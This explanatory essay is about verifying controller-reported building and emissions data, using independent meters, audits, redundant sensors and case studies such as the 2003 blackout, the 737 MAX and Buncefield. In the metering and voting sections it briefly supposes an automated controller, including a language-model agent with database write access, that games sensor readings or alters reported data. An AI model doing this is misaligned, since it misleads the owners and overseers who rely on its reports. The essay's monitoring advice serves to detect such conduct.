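A proper test starts by changing the physical quantity the sensor measures. For a room temperature sensor, that means warming the air around it and watching the dashboard, since typing a number into the software tests only the software. At the refinery, technicians often tested another level alarm, on a drum meant to catch overflow, by pushing its float with a rod. This showed that the switch worked when the float moved, but it did not reveal damage that probably kept the float from moving by itself.

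### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that failed silently

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric utility, were relying on the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. Their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm, and the system had no alarm for that failure. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind that event until it overflowed the memory set aside for it.

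Most of the rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighboring grid operators. FirstEnergy's own control room also had correct data about the grid, on screens the operators saw no reason to search. Between 3:05 and 3:42 pm, three of the utility's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. Other lines became overloaded, and the failures spread across eight US states and into Canada. Shepard (2003), in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, reports that 50 million people lost power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented this by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area.

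The FirstEnergy control room had clues that its systems had failed. Paper charts on the wall recorded the utility's load and the flow on important lines. When the computers behind them failed, the pens kept drawing the last valid value as a straight line, and there is no sign that anyone remarked on it. Neighboring utilities also telephoned. At 2:32 pm one of them, AEP, asked about a line that had briefly shut off and come back. The report was correct, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed it because his own tools showed nothing; his alarm system had stopped working a quarter of an hour earlier.

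FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when the main server failed at 2:41 and the backup at 2:54, but they didn't tell the operators. They had restarted the main server by 3:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running. The alarm process was running but still frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in again, and the computer staff didn't learn until 3:42 that they weren't.

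The regional coordinator, MISO, might have warned FirstEnergy, but it was having problems with its state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to estimate the voltages and flows across it. Soon after noon, the program's results stopped making sense. The measurements were real, but the model still listed a failed line as in service. An analyst corrected the entry, forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on and went to lunch. By the time someone noticed, another line had failed. The model did not show this failure, and a MISO operator mistakenly said that the line was working. The program returned to full automatic service at 4:04 pm, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

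NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the industry reliability organization's final report, blames the blackout on the decisions and inaction of people and organizations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. That is fair, since FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before and the utility already planned to replace the whole system. Still, part of the remedy is technical and cheap. A display can show the age of each reading, and the system can send a test alarm at the same time every day, so that the operator knows something has broken if the alarm doesn't arrive.

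### Sensor faults in ordinary buildings

It is hard to find out how many building sensors are wrong at any given time. *FADED*, a 2024 study of sensors in commercial buildings by Smagulova and Cerpa, gives no such rate. Smagulova and Cerpa explain that real data from faulty sensors are hard to collect, so most researchers, themselves included, add artificial faults to good or simulated data.

Estimates of the energy wasted are also imprecise. Smagulova and Cerpa cite an estimate that faults in US commercial buildings account for 0.3 to 1.8 quadrillion BTU of primary energy a year (roughly 90 to 530 terawatt-hours), a sixfold range. The estimate covers faults of every kind, including stuck valves and broken fans, so it gives only an upper limit on the energy wasted by bad sensors. Labor is easier to estimate, since inspecting and recalibrating a suspect system takes a technician from a few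 hours to a full day or more.

Smagulova and Cerpa sort sensor faults into five types. A sensor can be off by a constant amount (bias), move steadily away from the truth (drift), scale every value up or down (gain), become noisy, or fail completely and report one fixed number. Someone reading the log has a fair chance of spotting a flat line or heavy noise. Bias and gain are harder to spot because the curve still rises in the afternoon and falls at night, as a correct one would.

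Their remedy is to bring in temporary sensors. A technician places a thermometer and an airflow meter in the room for half an hour and has the building system change the supply air so that the readings must change. A program then compares the temporary sensors' data with the building's own. In tests on artificial faults, it identified the type of fault correctly at least 98.67% of the time. In a university building, it also found faulty sensors in rooms that were hot or poorly ventilated.

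Other errors enter between the sensor and the screen. *Trust the Raw Data?* (Brady and Lloyd, 2015) examines data from an IBM research site in Dublin. One meter there reported at irregular intervals and missed whole days. Late readings from a meter can look like a burst of abnormal use when they arrive. A single cable break cut off the temperature sensors at three neighboring desks, and a carbon dioxide sensor drifted because maintenance staff had missed a filter change. These are selected examples from one site, so they don't show how common such faults are.

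A water meter showed unusually high use, which might have been corrupted data but turned out to be a leak. Software that automatically deletes outliers would have deleted those readings, so the entry on gap-filling in a trace should also include what data the software discards.

### Tracing "cooling energy saved today"

Suppose an office dashboard shows "cooling energy saved today: 92 kWh". The numbers here are invented, but the chain from sensor to dashboard is ordinary. The building has one chiller, which cools water for the air conditioning.

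"Cooling energy" could mean the heat removed from the building or the electricity the chiller used to remove it, and here one is five times the other. The vendor says it means electricity. The chiller has no electricity meter of its own, so the software works from the water:

$$E_{\text{saved}} = E_{\text{baseline}} - \frac{\dot{m}\, c\, (T_{\text{return}} - T_{\text{supply}})\, t}{\text{COP}}$$

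Water flows through the chiller at 20 kg per second, arriving from the building at 12 °C and leaving at 7 °C. Cooling a kilogram of water by one degree removes 4.19 kJ of heat, so the chiller removes heat at 419 kW, or 4,190 kWh over its 10-hour run. The software divides this by a coefficient of performance (COP), the heat removed per unit of electricity, of 5 to get 838 kWh of electricity used. The baseline, an estimate of what the chiller would have used without the new controller, is 930 kWh, so the estimated saving is 92 kWh.

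| Link | Where it comes from | Status | Can the controller or vendor write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flow | Pump speed the controller requested, scaled by a test at installation | Command record plus an assumption | Yes |
| Water temperatures | Two sensors in the pipes | Measured | Not at the sensor |
| Calibration offsets | Settings entered at installation | Assumed still correct | Yes |
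| Running time | Log of "on" commands | Command record | Yes |
| Heat removed | Formula | Calculated | Yes |
| COP | Manufacturer's data sheet | Assumed | Yes |
| Averages and gaps | Vendor's software | Calculated, with gaps assumed | Yes |
| Baseline | Vendor's model | Estimate | Yes |
| Stored and displayed total | Vendor's database | Copy of the result | Yes |

The two temperatures are the only measurements in the chain, and a small error in either has a large effect on the reported saving because the saving is a small difference between two large numbers. If the return sensor reads half a degree low, the calculated electricity falls by a tenth, to 754 kWh, and the reported saving almost doubles, to 176 kWh. Counting one missing hour as zero would have the same effect. If the chiller is dirty and its real COP is 4.5, it used about 931 kWh and saved nothing, but the dashboard still shows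 a saving of 92 kWh.

An electricity meter on the chiller would replace everything in the table between the water flow and the COP with one measurement. The baseline would remain, because no instrument can measure electricity that a building didn't use.

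## Installing a meter the controller does not run

An independent meter is one whose sensor, wiring, software and data cannot be altered by the controller or its vendor. An electricity meter on the chiller gives the owner a real measurement, but it is not independent if the vendor picks it, enters its scaling factor and collects its readings.

### What has to be separate

Few meters are independent in every respect, so it helps to check each respect on its own.

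| Line of independence | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The meter has its own sensing element on the cable or pipe | A drifting or badly placed sensor that misleads both figures |
| Power | The meter keeps running when the controller's panel loses power | Gaps that fall just when the controller is in trouble |
| Wiring | The signal doesn't pass through the controller's panel | Loose, swapped or rerouted connections |
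| Software | The vendor can't change the meter's scaling, clock or firmware | An altered setting |
| Data path | Readings reach the owner's own store first | Deleted, edited or filtered readings |
| Ownership | Someone other than the vendor decides where the meter goes and who opens it | Removal, relocation or reconfiguration |
| Payment | Whoever runs the meter earns nothing extra from a good result | Pressure to report favorably |

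A typical submeter, meaning a meter on one machine or circuit, is only partly independent of the controller. The owner buys it, and an electrician clamps its independent sensors around the chiller's cables. Someone then connects it to the building management system because the network is already there, so the data path is not independent.

Nearly all electricity meters show a running total on their own display, so comparing photographs of the display taken on the first of each month is an inexpensive way to measure monthly energy use without relying on the data sent to the dashboard. Where a language-model agent can write to the building's database, the meter's readings should also go to a store that the agent can only read.

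*The Smart Building's Evidence Problem*, a trade-press essay, similarly argues that the systems that act on a building shouldn't hold the only record of what happened in it. The essay promotes a particular kind of air-quality record, but the argument applies to any controller.

The utility's revenue meter, which it uses for billing, usually passes on all seven lines. The utility owns and seals the meter and reads it over its own network. It also earns more when the reading is higher, so its interest is opposed to that of a vendor who wants consumption to look low.

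This meter shows how much electricity crossed the property line, but not which machine used it, whether the rooms were comfortable, or what the building would have used without the new software. If there are solar panels or a battery behind the meter, it records only the net flow. A whole-building total can also hide a large error in one machine's reported use. Suppose the office with the chiller uses 6,000 kWh on a summer day, and the vendor's software understates the chiller's 838 kWh by a tenth. The missing 84 kWh is 1.4% of the building's total, much less than the total normally varies with weather and occupancy.

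### Four ways to get a second reading

| Option | Accuracy | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent meter | About 0.5–2% for electricity | Hardware, an electrician and often a short shutdown | Continuous, on one circuit |
| Temporary reference instrument | Often the best, if recently calibrated | A technician's visit, with one instrument shared among many sites | Days or weeks |
| Spot reading by a person | As good as the handheld instrument or display | Minutes of labor | One moment, or a whole month if the display shows a running total |
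| Remote observation | Coarse | Low per site once the satellite or camera exists | Wide and repeated, but it blurs neighboring sources together |

Spot readings are weakest for quantities that leave no running total, such as temperature or air pollution. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied places in the United States that measured air quality one day in every six, under a federal schedule. Satellite data for the same areas showed significantly worse air on the unmonitored days. Even perfectly accurate instruments would still have produced a misleading record, because pollution was lower on the days they measured.

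Remote observation works best for choosing where to inspect. According to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026), China's environment ministry made nearly 40% fewer on-site checks in 2025 but found problems at a higher rate. Officials credit satellites, AI and data analysis. Some of that rise is expected when inspectors stop visiting places that look clean, so the higher rate doesn't show how many violations they now miss.

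### What an accuracy class promises

Electricity meters come in accuracy classes, and the class number is roughly the largest error, in percent, that the standard allows under reference conditions. The American standard ANSI C12.20 has classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The international IEC 62053 series runs from class 0.1S, for very large loads, to class 2, for ordinary household meters. European law uses letters, with A, B and C corresponding to about 2%, 1% and 0.5%.

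A meter's guaranteed accuracy is lower at light loads. A class 0.5S meter may be off by 1% when the current is below 5% of its rated value, which matters for a chiller that idles for much of the spring. Large loads also need current transformers, which scale the current down to a level the meter can handle and have their own error limits.

A standard uncertainty is one standard deviation of the likely error, so it is smaller than the class limit. If a meter's error is equally likely to lie anywhere within ±0.5%, its standard uncertainty is 0.5% divided by the square root of three, or 0.29%. Adding current transformers of the same class brings the combined standard uncertainty to about 0.4%, and a small allowance for light loads makes 0.5% a reasonable working figure.

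Installation mistakes can matter far more than all of this. If an electrician clamps one of three current sensors on backwards, the meter will show a balanced load at a third of its true value. The new meter therefore needs to be checked against a portable instrument on the day it is installed.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose the controller's figure has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the independent meter's is 0.5%. If the two errors are unrelated, the uncertainty of the difference between them is

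$$u_c = \sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 2.1\%$$

A gap is usually considered significant when it exceeds twice the combined uncertainty. That threshold is about 4%, or 35 kWh on the chiller's 838 kWh. Even with nothing wrong, about one comparison in twenty will exceed it, so an owner who compares monthly should expect a false alarm every year or two. Buying a 0.2% meter would barely lower the threshold, because nearly all of the combined uncertainty comes from the controller's 2%.

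A controller that always reads 3% low would usually pass the check, because a bias of that size has only about a three in ten chance of producing a gap above 4% in any single comparison. Yet 3% of the chiller's electricity is 25 kWh a day, more than a quarter of the 92 kWh saving reported on the dashboard.

Repetition helps because random errors partly cancel and a steady bias doesn't. If the controller's 2% is day-to-day scatter and the meter's 0.5% is a fixed calibration error, the uncertainty of the average gap over $n$ comparisons is

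$$u_{\text{avg}} = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{n} + 0.5^2}$$

| Number of comparisons | Average gap that stands out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% |
| 4 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1.1% |

Ten days of comparison would therefore normally expose the 3% bias. It may take longer because neighboring days tend to have similar weather and therefore similar errors. Adding more days cannot lower the threshold below 1%, which is twice the meter's fixed error.

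The owner can't tell from repeated gaps between the meter's readings and the controller's reports which of the two is wrong. The same gaps would appear if the controller were accurate and the meter read 3% high. Before the owner can blame the controller, someone has to calibrate the meter by comparing it with a reference of known accuracy.

### Power plants that measure their own emissions

Regulators of large smokestacks have relied on self-reported telemetry for decades. A continuous emissions monitor draws gas from the stack and records the concentration of pollutants such as sulfur dioxide (SO2) hour by hour. The plant operator owns and maintains the monitor and reports its data. EPA's *40 CFR 60 Appendix F*, a US quality-assurance rule that took effect in December 1987, makes owners and operators responsible for the quality of the data used to judge their compliance. Such a monitor fails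 most of the independence criteria in the table above. US regulators leave the operator in control of it but require a series of checks.

The main check is the relative accuracy test audit. A test crew brings its own instruments, samples the same stack gas by an officially approved reference method, and compares the results with what the plant's monitor recorded over the same minutes. For power plants under the acid rain program, the crew makes at least nine such runs. The score is

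$$RA = \frac{|\bar{d}| + |cc|}{\overline{RM}} \times 100\%$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between the reference method and the monitor, $\overline{RM}$ is the average reference value, and $cc$ is a margin for random scatter, which grows as results vary more from run to run. An SO2 monitor normally passes at 10% or less. If it scores 7.5% or less, the plant's next audit is due in a year instead of about six months.

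Suppose nine runs give a reference average of 100 parts per million, the monitor averages 96, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3. The margin $cc$ is 2.3, so the score is 6.3% and the monitor passes. But it reads low by 4, which is more than scatter would explain. The rules then require the operator to multiply later readings by a correction factor, here 1 + 4/96, or about 1.04. The rules allow no matching reduction for a monitor that reads high, so the plant bears the error until the operator repairs the monitor.

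Two supporting requirements apply before the crew arrives. J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), which reproduces the federal specifications, requires the operator to put the monitor where its readings directly represent the unit's total emissions. The operator must also keep a written quality-assurance plan that, under the same specifications, identifies the equations and conversion factors affecting calibration, which is much the same information as the conversion entry in a trace.

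The audit is limited because it covers only a few hours and the operator knows the date in advance. Between audits, the evidence comes from calibration checks by the operator's own staff.

A monitor that is switched off can't fail an audit, so the rules also penalize missing data. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the current federal text, specifies what operators must report for each hour without a valid SO2 reading, based on how reliable the monitor has been over roughly the past year of operation.

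| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | At least the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | At least the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

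A plant with a reliable monitor is not penalized for a brief repair, but one whose monitor is chronically broken must report emissions as if it were running at its dirtiest. Operators can instead use data from a certified backup monitor, so they also have a reason to buy one.

The same idea would work on the chiller, where counting one missing hour as zero almost doubled the reported saving. If the contract instead filled that hour with the highest recent reading, say 110 kWh, the saving would fall from 92 to 66 kWh, and the vendor would have good reason to prevent gaps in the data.

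Gaps in the data sometimes fall at times that suit the operator. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a pollution monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that people suspected had been deliberately shut down during a 2013 traffic jam. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A statistical pattern can't prove that anyone shut off a monitor deliberately, but a building owner can run the same check to see whether missing hours coincide with hot afternoons or failed tests.

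### Chinese smokestacks and a satellite

China supplies the best evidence on what happens when someone compares self-reported figures with an outside measurement. On July 1, 2014, the SO2 limit for existing coal plants there fell from 400 milligrams per cubic meter to 200 in most places and 50 in "key regions", which were more polluted and populous.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected hourly monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces. Reported concentrations across all plants fell by 13.9% after the deadline. They checked these reports against data from a NASA satellite instrument that estimates the SO2 in the column of air above the ground, averaged over a circle of 35 km around each plant. Since most Chinese plants have close neighbors, they restricted this comparison to 35 relatively isolated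 ones.

| Isolated plants | New limit (mg/m³) | Change reported by plants | Change in satellite data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside key regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

(These are log changes, which overstate large falls. The 50.9% is a drop of about 40% in everyday terms.)

Outside the key regions, the two sources broadly agree. The satellite data should show a smaller decline, because the circle contains other sources of SO2. When Karplus and colleagues kept only the most isolated plants, the two declines were nearly equal. In the key regions, plants reported the biggest improvement, but the satellite data show none.

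Falsified or selectively omitted data would explain this. So would a plant that shifted production to boilers without monitors, in which case every reading could be correct. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that nearby factories had increased their emissions. They also found that, after the deadline, plants in key regions often reported much better compliance following a few weeks of missing data. This looks suspicious, but repairing a filter could produce the same pattern.

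The key-region result is based on 190 plant-months, compared with 711 elsewhere. If key-region plants had shown the same ratio of satellite to reported decline as the others, the satellite figure would have fallen by about 33%. The actual result differs from that by a little under two standard errors, calculated roughly from the published standard errors. A difference of that size is a fairly strong reason to inspect the plants, though it would only weakly support a fine.

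Misreporting was also far from universal. Just after the deadline, plants in key regions reported exceeding the new limit in around half of all hours, and they had no reason to invent violations. Karplus and colleagues note that penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

### Changing only the data path

A second Chinese study almost completely isolates one kind of independence, which is in how readings reach the central government. Before 2013, city environmental bureaus measured outdoor air and passed the results to the central government, which didn't validate them. Officials' careers depended partly on those results. The government then connected the stations to a system that sends readings to Beijing in real time. The instruments and measuring method for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) stayed the same.

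Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after automation. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average level after automation, and stayed higher. Automating a station should not change the air quality itself, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump.

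In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues address several other explanations for the jump in reported PM10. Cities could choose when to automate before a deadline, so some might have picked a season that hid the change, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that switched on the deadline itself. Stricter rules on how many hours a station must record didn't cause the jump either. Nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined a city's official score, rose by only 6%, and SO2 showed no significant change. Officials had the most reason to understate PM10, because it determined the score more than 90% of the time.

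Of the 74 cities with enough data to judge individually, 33 showed a statistically significant jump. Jumps tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities. The fix offers building owners some encouragement because it left the PM10 sensors in place and changed who received their data first.

### Tampering after automation

Automation prevented one kind of tampering but left others possible. City bureaus still maintained the stations, and the environment ministry reported cases of people spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials obstructed the air inlets. In 2016 the central government transferred maintenance from the cities to six private firms that it chose and paid.

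Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began giving these firms other business. Relative to the other five firms, the chance that a city had signed a contract with its assigned operator rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, reported pollution fell by 3.3% to 5%, while satellite-based estimates didn't change. The rise in contracts was concentrated in cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

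Nobody observed an operator changing a reading, and the satellite estimates track the ground stations only loosely, so they could have missed a small real improvement. Still, the study shows how payment can compromise a monitor that is independent in every other respect. An owner therefore needs to know whether the firm that reads the meter also hopes to sell something to the vendor.

Private testing firms that work directly for polluters have a worse record. China opened environmental testing to the market in 2015, partly so that local bureaus would no longer be, as one official put it, "both an athlete and a referee". Caixin's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019) found that firms competed on price and cut their costs by inventing data. Between October 2022 and December 2024, authorities caught 1,968 testing firms falsifying results and referred 167 cases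 for prosecution, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *表演式采样、伪造数据？* (2026). In one recent case, a crew filmed itself pretending to sample groundwater wells in seven villages, then filled the sample bottles with drinking water from people's homes. Nobody has published how many firms the authorities examined, so we can't calculate what share were caught.

Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that new rules took effect in January and August 2026, but the environment minister still called the problem serious that September.

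Another case may have been an honest mistake. In May 2026, inspectors in the city of Zibo visited a chemical company after the ministry flagged high readings of organic pollutants in the area. They found that a wrong setting in a data logger had been making a gas boiler's nitrogen oxide figures 90% too low. *在线监测数据失真 淄博临淄聚发化工有限公司被淄博市生态环境局罚款 2 万元* (半岛网, 2026) reprints the penalty notice, which describes a photograph of the logger showing an excess-air coefficient of 12. The legal reference condition of 3.5% oxygen corresponds to a coefficient of 1.2. This tenfold difference accounts for the whole error, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point.

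The maintenance contractor had run its routine comparison tests without checking the logger's settings against the original test report. The city treated the case as a breach of monitoring rules and imposed the minimum fine of 20,000 yuan (under $3,000). A second gas sensor feeding the same logger would have produced the same wrong reading, so software has its own row in the table of independence.

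### When the meter costs more than the error

Owners often object that independent metering costs more than the misreporting it would catch. For small equipment they are frequently right.

The chiller example, with invented prices, shows when a permanent meter is worth buying. The meter costs $3,000 to install, lasts ten years and needs $100 of upkeep a year, so it costs $400 a year. The chiller runs 150 days a year, electricity costs 15 cents per kWh, and the vendor's fee is half of the claimed saving. If the controller's figure is 3% low, the owner overpays by about $280 a year, and the meter isn't worth buying. If the chiller is dirty and the claimed saving of 92 kWh a day does not exist, the owner overpays by about $1,035 a year. The meter is worth buying to prevent an overpayment that large only if the owner thinks there is at least a four in ten chance of one.

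A cheaper check or a larger machine changes the result. A technician with a portable meter might charge $150 for a week's comparison each year, which is worthwhile if the chance of such an error is about one in seven. A permanent meter costs much the same on a large machine as on a small one, so on a chiller ten times the size it is worthwhile at a chance of 4%. It therefore makes sense to put permanent meters on the few largest loads, move a portable one around the rest, and leave the classroom fan unmetered.

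This calculation includes only the owner's money, but a false figure often harms other people. When Chinese cities automated their air monitors, online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Greenstone and colleagues can't separate the effect of more accurate readings from that of the publicity around them, but at least some people had probably been breathing air they would have filtered if they had known. That harm wouldn't have appeared in any city bureau's accounts, so regulators and grid operators have reason to require meters that the owner of a single machine wouldn't buy.

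## Adding redundant sensors and a voting rule

When an independent meter and the controller's figure disagree, a third instrument can usually show which is wrong. If three thermometers in a classroom read 20.1, 20.3 and 23.0 °C, the 23.0 °C reading is probably wrong, and software can use the middle value, 20.3 °C, without waiting for anyone to investigate. The average, 21.1 °C, is a worse choice because the one high reading raises it by nearly a degree. The middle value is also harder to manipulate. A controller that learned to warm the air around one thermometer could raise the average, but it would have to warm the air around two to raise the middle value by much.

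Real sensors never agree exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which can again be twice the combined uncertainty. For two thermometers with a standard uncertainty of 0.25 °C each, that is 0.7 °C. Most systems also require the gap to last for some time, because a brief gap may only mean that someone opened a window next to one of the sensors.

### One out of two, two out of three

Engineers name voting rules by how many of the sensors must signal for an action before the system takes it. Under one-out-of-two voting (1oo2), either of two sensors can shut a machine down, while two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) requires signals from at least two of three. Choosing a rule means balancing missed faults, where the machine keeps running in real danger, against false trips, where it stops for no reason.

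Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm.

| Rule | Missed fault | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The two-out-of-three figure is the chance that at least two of three sensors are wrong at once. With $p$ = 0.01, it is

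$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.000298 \approx 0.03\%$$

One-out-of-two voting suits a fuel tank, where an overflow can kill people and a needless stop wastes an hour. However, staff who deal with a false trip every week may start bypassing the sensors, and then the low rate of missed faults no longer applies. Two-out-of-three voting keeps both missed faults and false trips low, and a technician can remove one sensor for repair while the other two keep working. It requires one more sensor, which isn't worth the money for most rooms in an office building.

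### The 737 MAX: two sensors fitted, one in use

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Each had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

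The MAX had a new software function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The US aviation regulator found in its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) that MCAS relied on a single vane. When that vane read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. The pilots could counter it with a trim switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch.

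On the Lion Air aircraft, mechanics had just fitted a replacement vane that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated. The flight recorder logged a gap of about 21 degrees between the two vanes' readings from the takeoff run until the end of the recording. That gap was evidence of a fault, but MCAS didn't compare the vanes. An AOA DISAGREE alert was supposed to warn the pilots of such a gap. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, which Lion Air's aircraft lacked. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely by switching off the motor that MCAS was driving, but they had no AOA DISAGREE alert to report.

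The NTSB, the US accident investigator, said the vane on the Ethiopian aircraft broke off when it hit something, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left this evidence out of their final report. The dispute doesn't affect the point about redundancy, because the official reports on both crashes list reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) and AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describe these findings.

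Boeing's redesigned software compares the two vanes' readings and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the vanes' normal tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The software also takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous output. This damps an oscillating reading, but it can't replace a third sensor because the previous output comes from the same two vanes.

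The redesign is roughly a two-out-of-two vote. It almost rules out a false activation from one bad vane, but MCAS is lost whenever the vanes disagree. That loss is acceptable because the aircraft doesn't need MCAS to fly. Flight tests described in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) from EASA, the European regulator, confirmed that the aircraft stays stable without it. An office chiller can likewise stop for an hour when its two sensors disagree. Ventilation in an operating theater has to keep running, so it needs a third sensor or some other way to tell which reading is right.

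Boeing has since added a model-based check to the 737 MAX. *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (Boeing, 2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each angle-of-attack vane moves as it should at takeoff and in other situations. The monitors let the display show whether the left or right vane is faulty. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them. That is encouraging, though a test on past failures can't show how the monitors would handle a new kind. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that existing MAX aircraft must have enhanced angle-of-attack protection by October 2029, nearly eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

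The review also notes that the aircraft's air data computer marks a reading as "valid" as long as the sensor's electrical circuit is intact, even if the vane is bent or miscalibrated. The FAA calls the wrong readings that keep this label "valid erroneous" data. Building dashboards have the same problem, since a green tick beside a room temperature usually means only that a number arrived.

### Failures that sensors share

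The 0.03% figure depends on the sensors failing independently, but their failures are rarely completely independent. A common-cause failure is a single event or weakness that disables several supposedly separate sensors at once, like the cable break at the IBM site in Dublin.

A simple way to include this is to assume that some fraction $\beta$ of each sensor's failures hits all three together. The chance that the majority is wrong is then approximately

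$$\beta p + 3\,[(1-\beta)\,p]^2$$

With $p$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 5%, the shared failures contribute 0.05% and the independent ones about 0.03%. The total is about 0.08%, so a modest shared weakness has more than doubled the risk. Buying more sensors barely helps:

| Sensors, majority vote | No shared failures | 5% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
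| 5 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.10% |

An owner who has three sensors should therefore spend any further money on making them less alike. $\beta$ is always a rough guess, because shared failures are too rare at any one site to measure it. Engineers commonly assume a value between 1% and 10%, depending on how well separated the sensors are.

Shared causes are also easy to overlook. When EASA examined the MAX for them, it found that damage to a single wire bundle between the cockpit and the tail could move the stabilizer, which MCAS also moves, without any command. The original certification should have eliminated this risk. The FAA reports that Boeing rerouted the wiring in 12 areas of the aircraft.

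Redundant computers can also share an input. In the redesigned 737 MAX, two flight control computers check each other's commands to the stabilizer. For this check, the standby computer switches to the data the operating computer is using, because different inputs would make two healthy computers disagree. Such differences did switch on a warning light during a test flight. However, with shared data, the comparison can expose a faulty chip but not a faulty angle-of-attack vane. A vendor who advertises two redundant controllers should be able to tell the owner whether they read the same sensors.

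The worst shared cause is a controller that can alter all three channels. For this threat $\beta$ is 100%, so the vote gives no protection. If there is a 2% chance that the controller's software misstates every channel, the chance of a wrong majority is about 2%, however many sensors the building has. Three thermometers wired to one gateway that the vendor can configure are exposed to this threat.

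A controller that can alter two channels out of three is almost as bad, because the vote will then discard the only correct reading. The independent meter should therefore stay out of the vote, and the system should raise an alarm when the meter's reading differs from the voted value. The data store should also keep every sensor's reading next to the voted value, since an owner who has only the voted value can't see that the sensors disagreed.

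### Buncefield: a gauge and a switch

The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005 had both a gauge and a separate high-level switch. The gauge measured the fuel level and showed it in the control room. The switch, set above all the gauge's alarms, was supposed to automatically sound an alarm and close the valves on incoming pipelines. Both devices failed on the same night. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the UK regulators for major hazards, explains how they failed.

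Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 6:50 pm on Saturday, December 10. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The three high-level alarms were in effect one sensor with three thresholds, because they all depended on the gauge's reading, which stayed too low to trigger them. Supervisors usually relied on the alarms, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen.

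At 5:37 am petrol started spilling from vents in the roof. A vapor cloud spread to a diameter of about 360 meters, and at 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire engulfed over 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was quiet.

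The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to keep the lever horizontal between tests, but the manufacturer hadn't made this clear, and the contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the disabled position after a test or drop into it.

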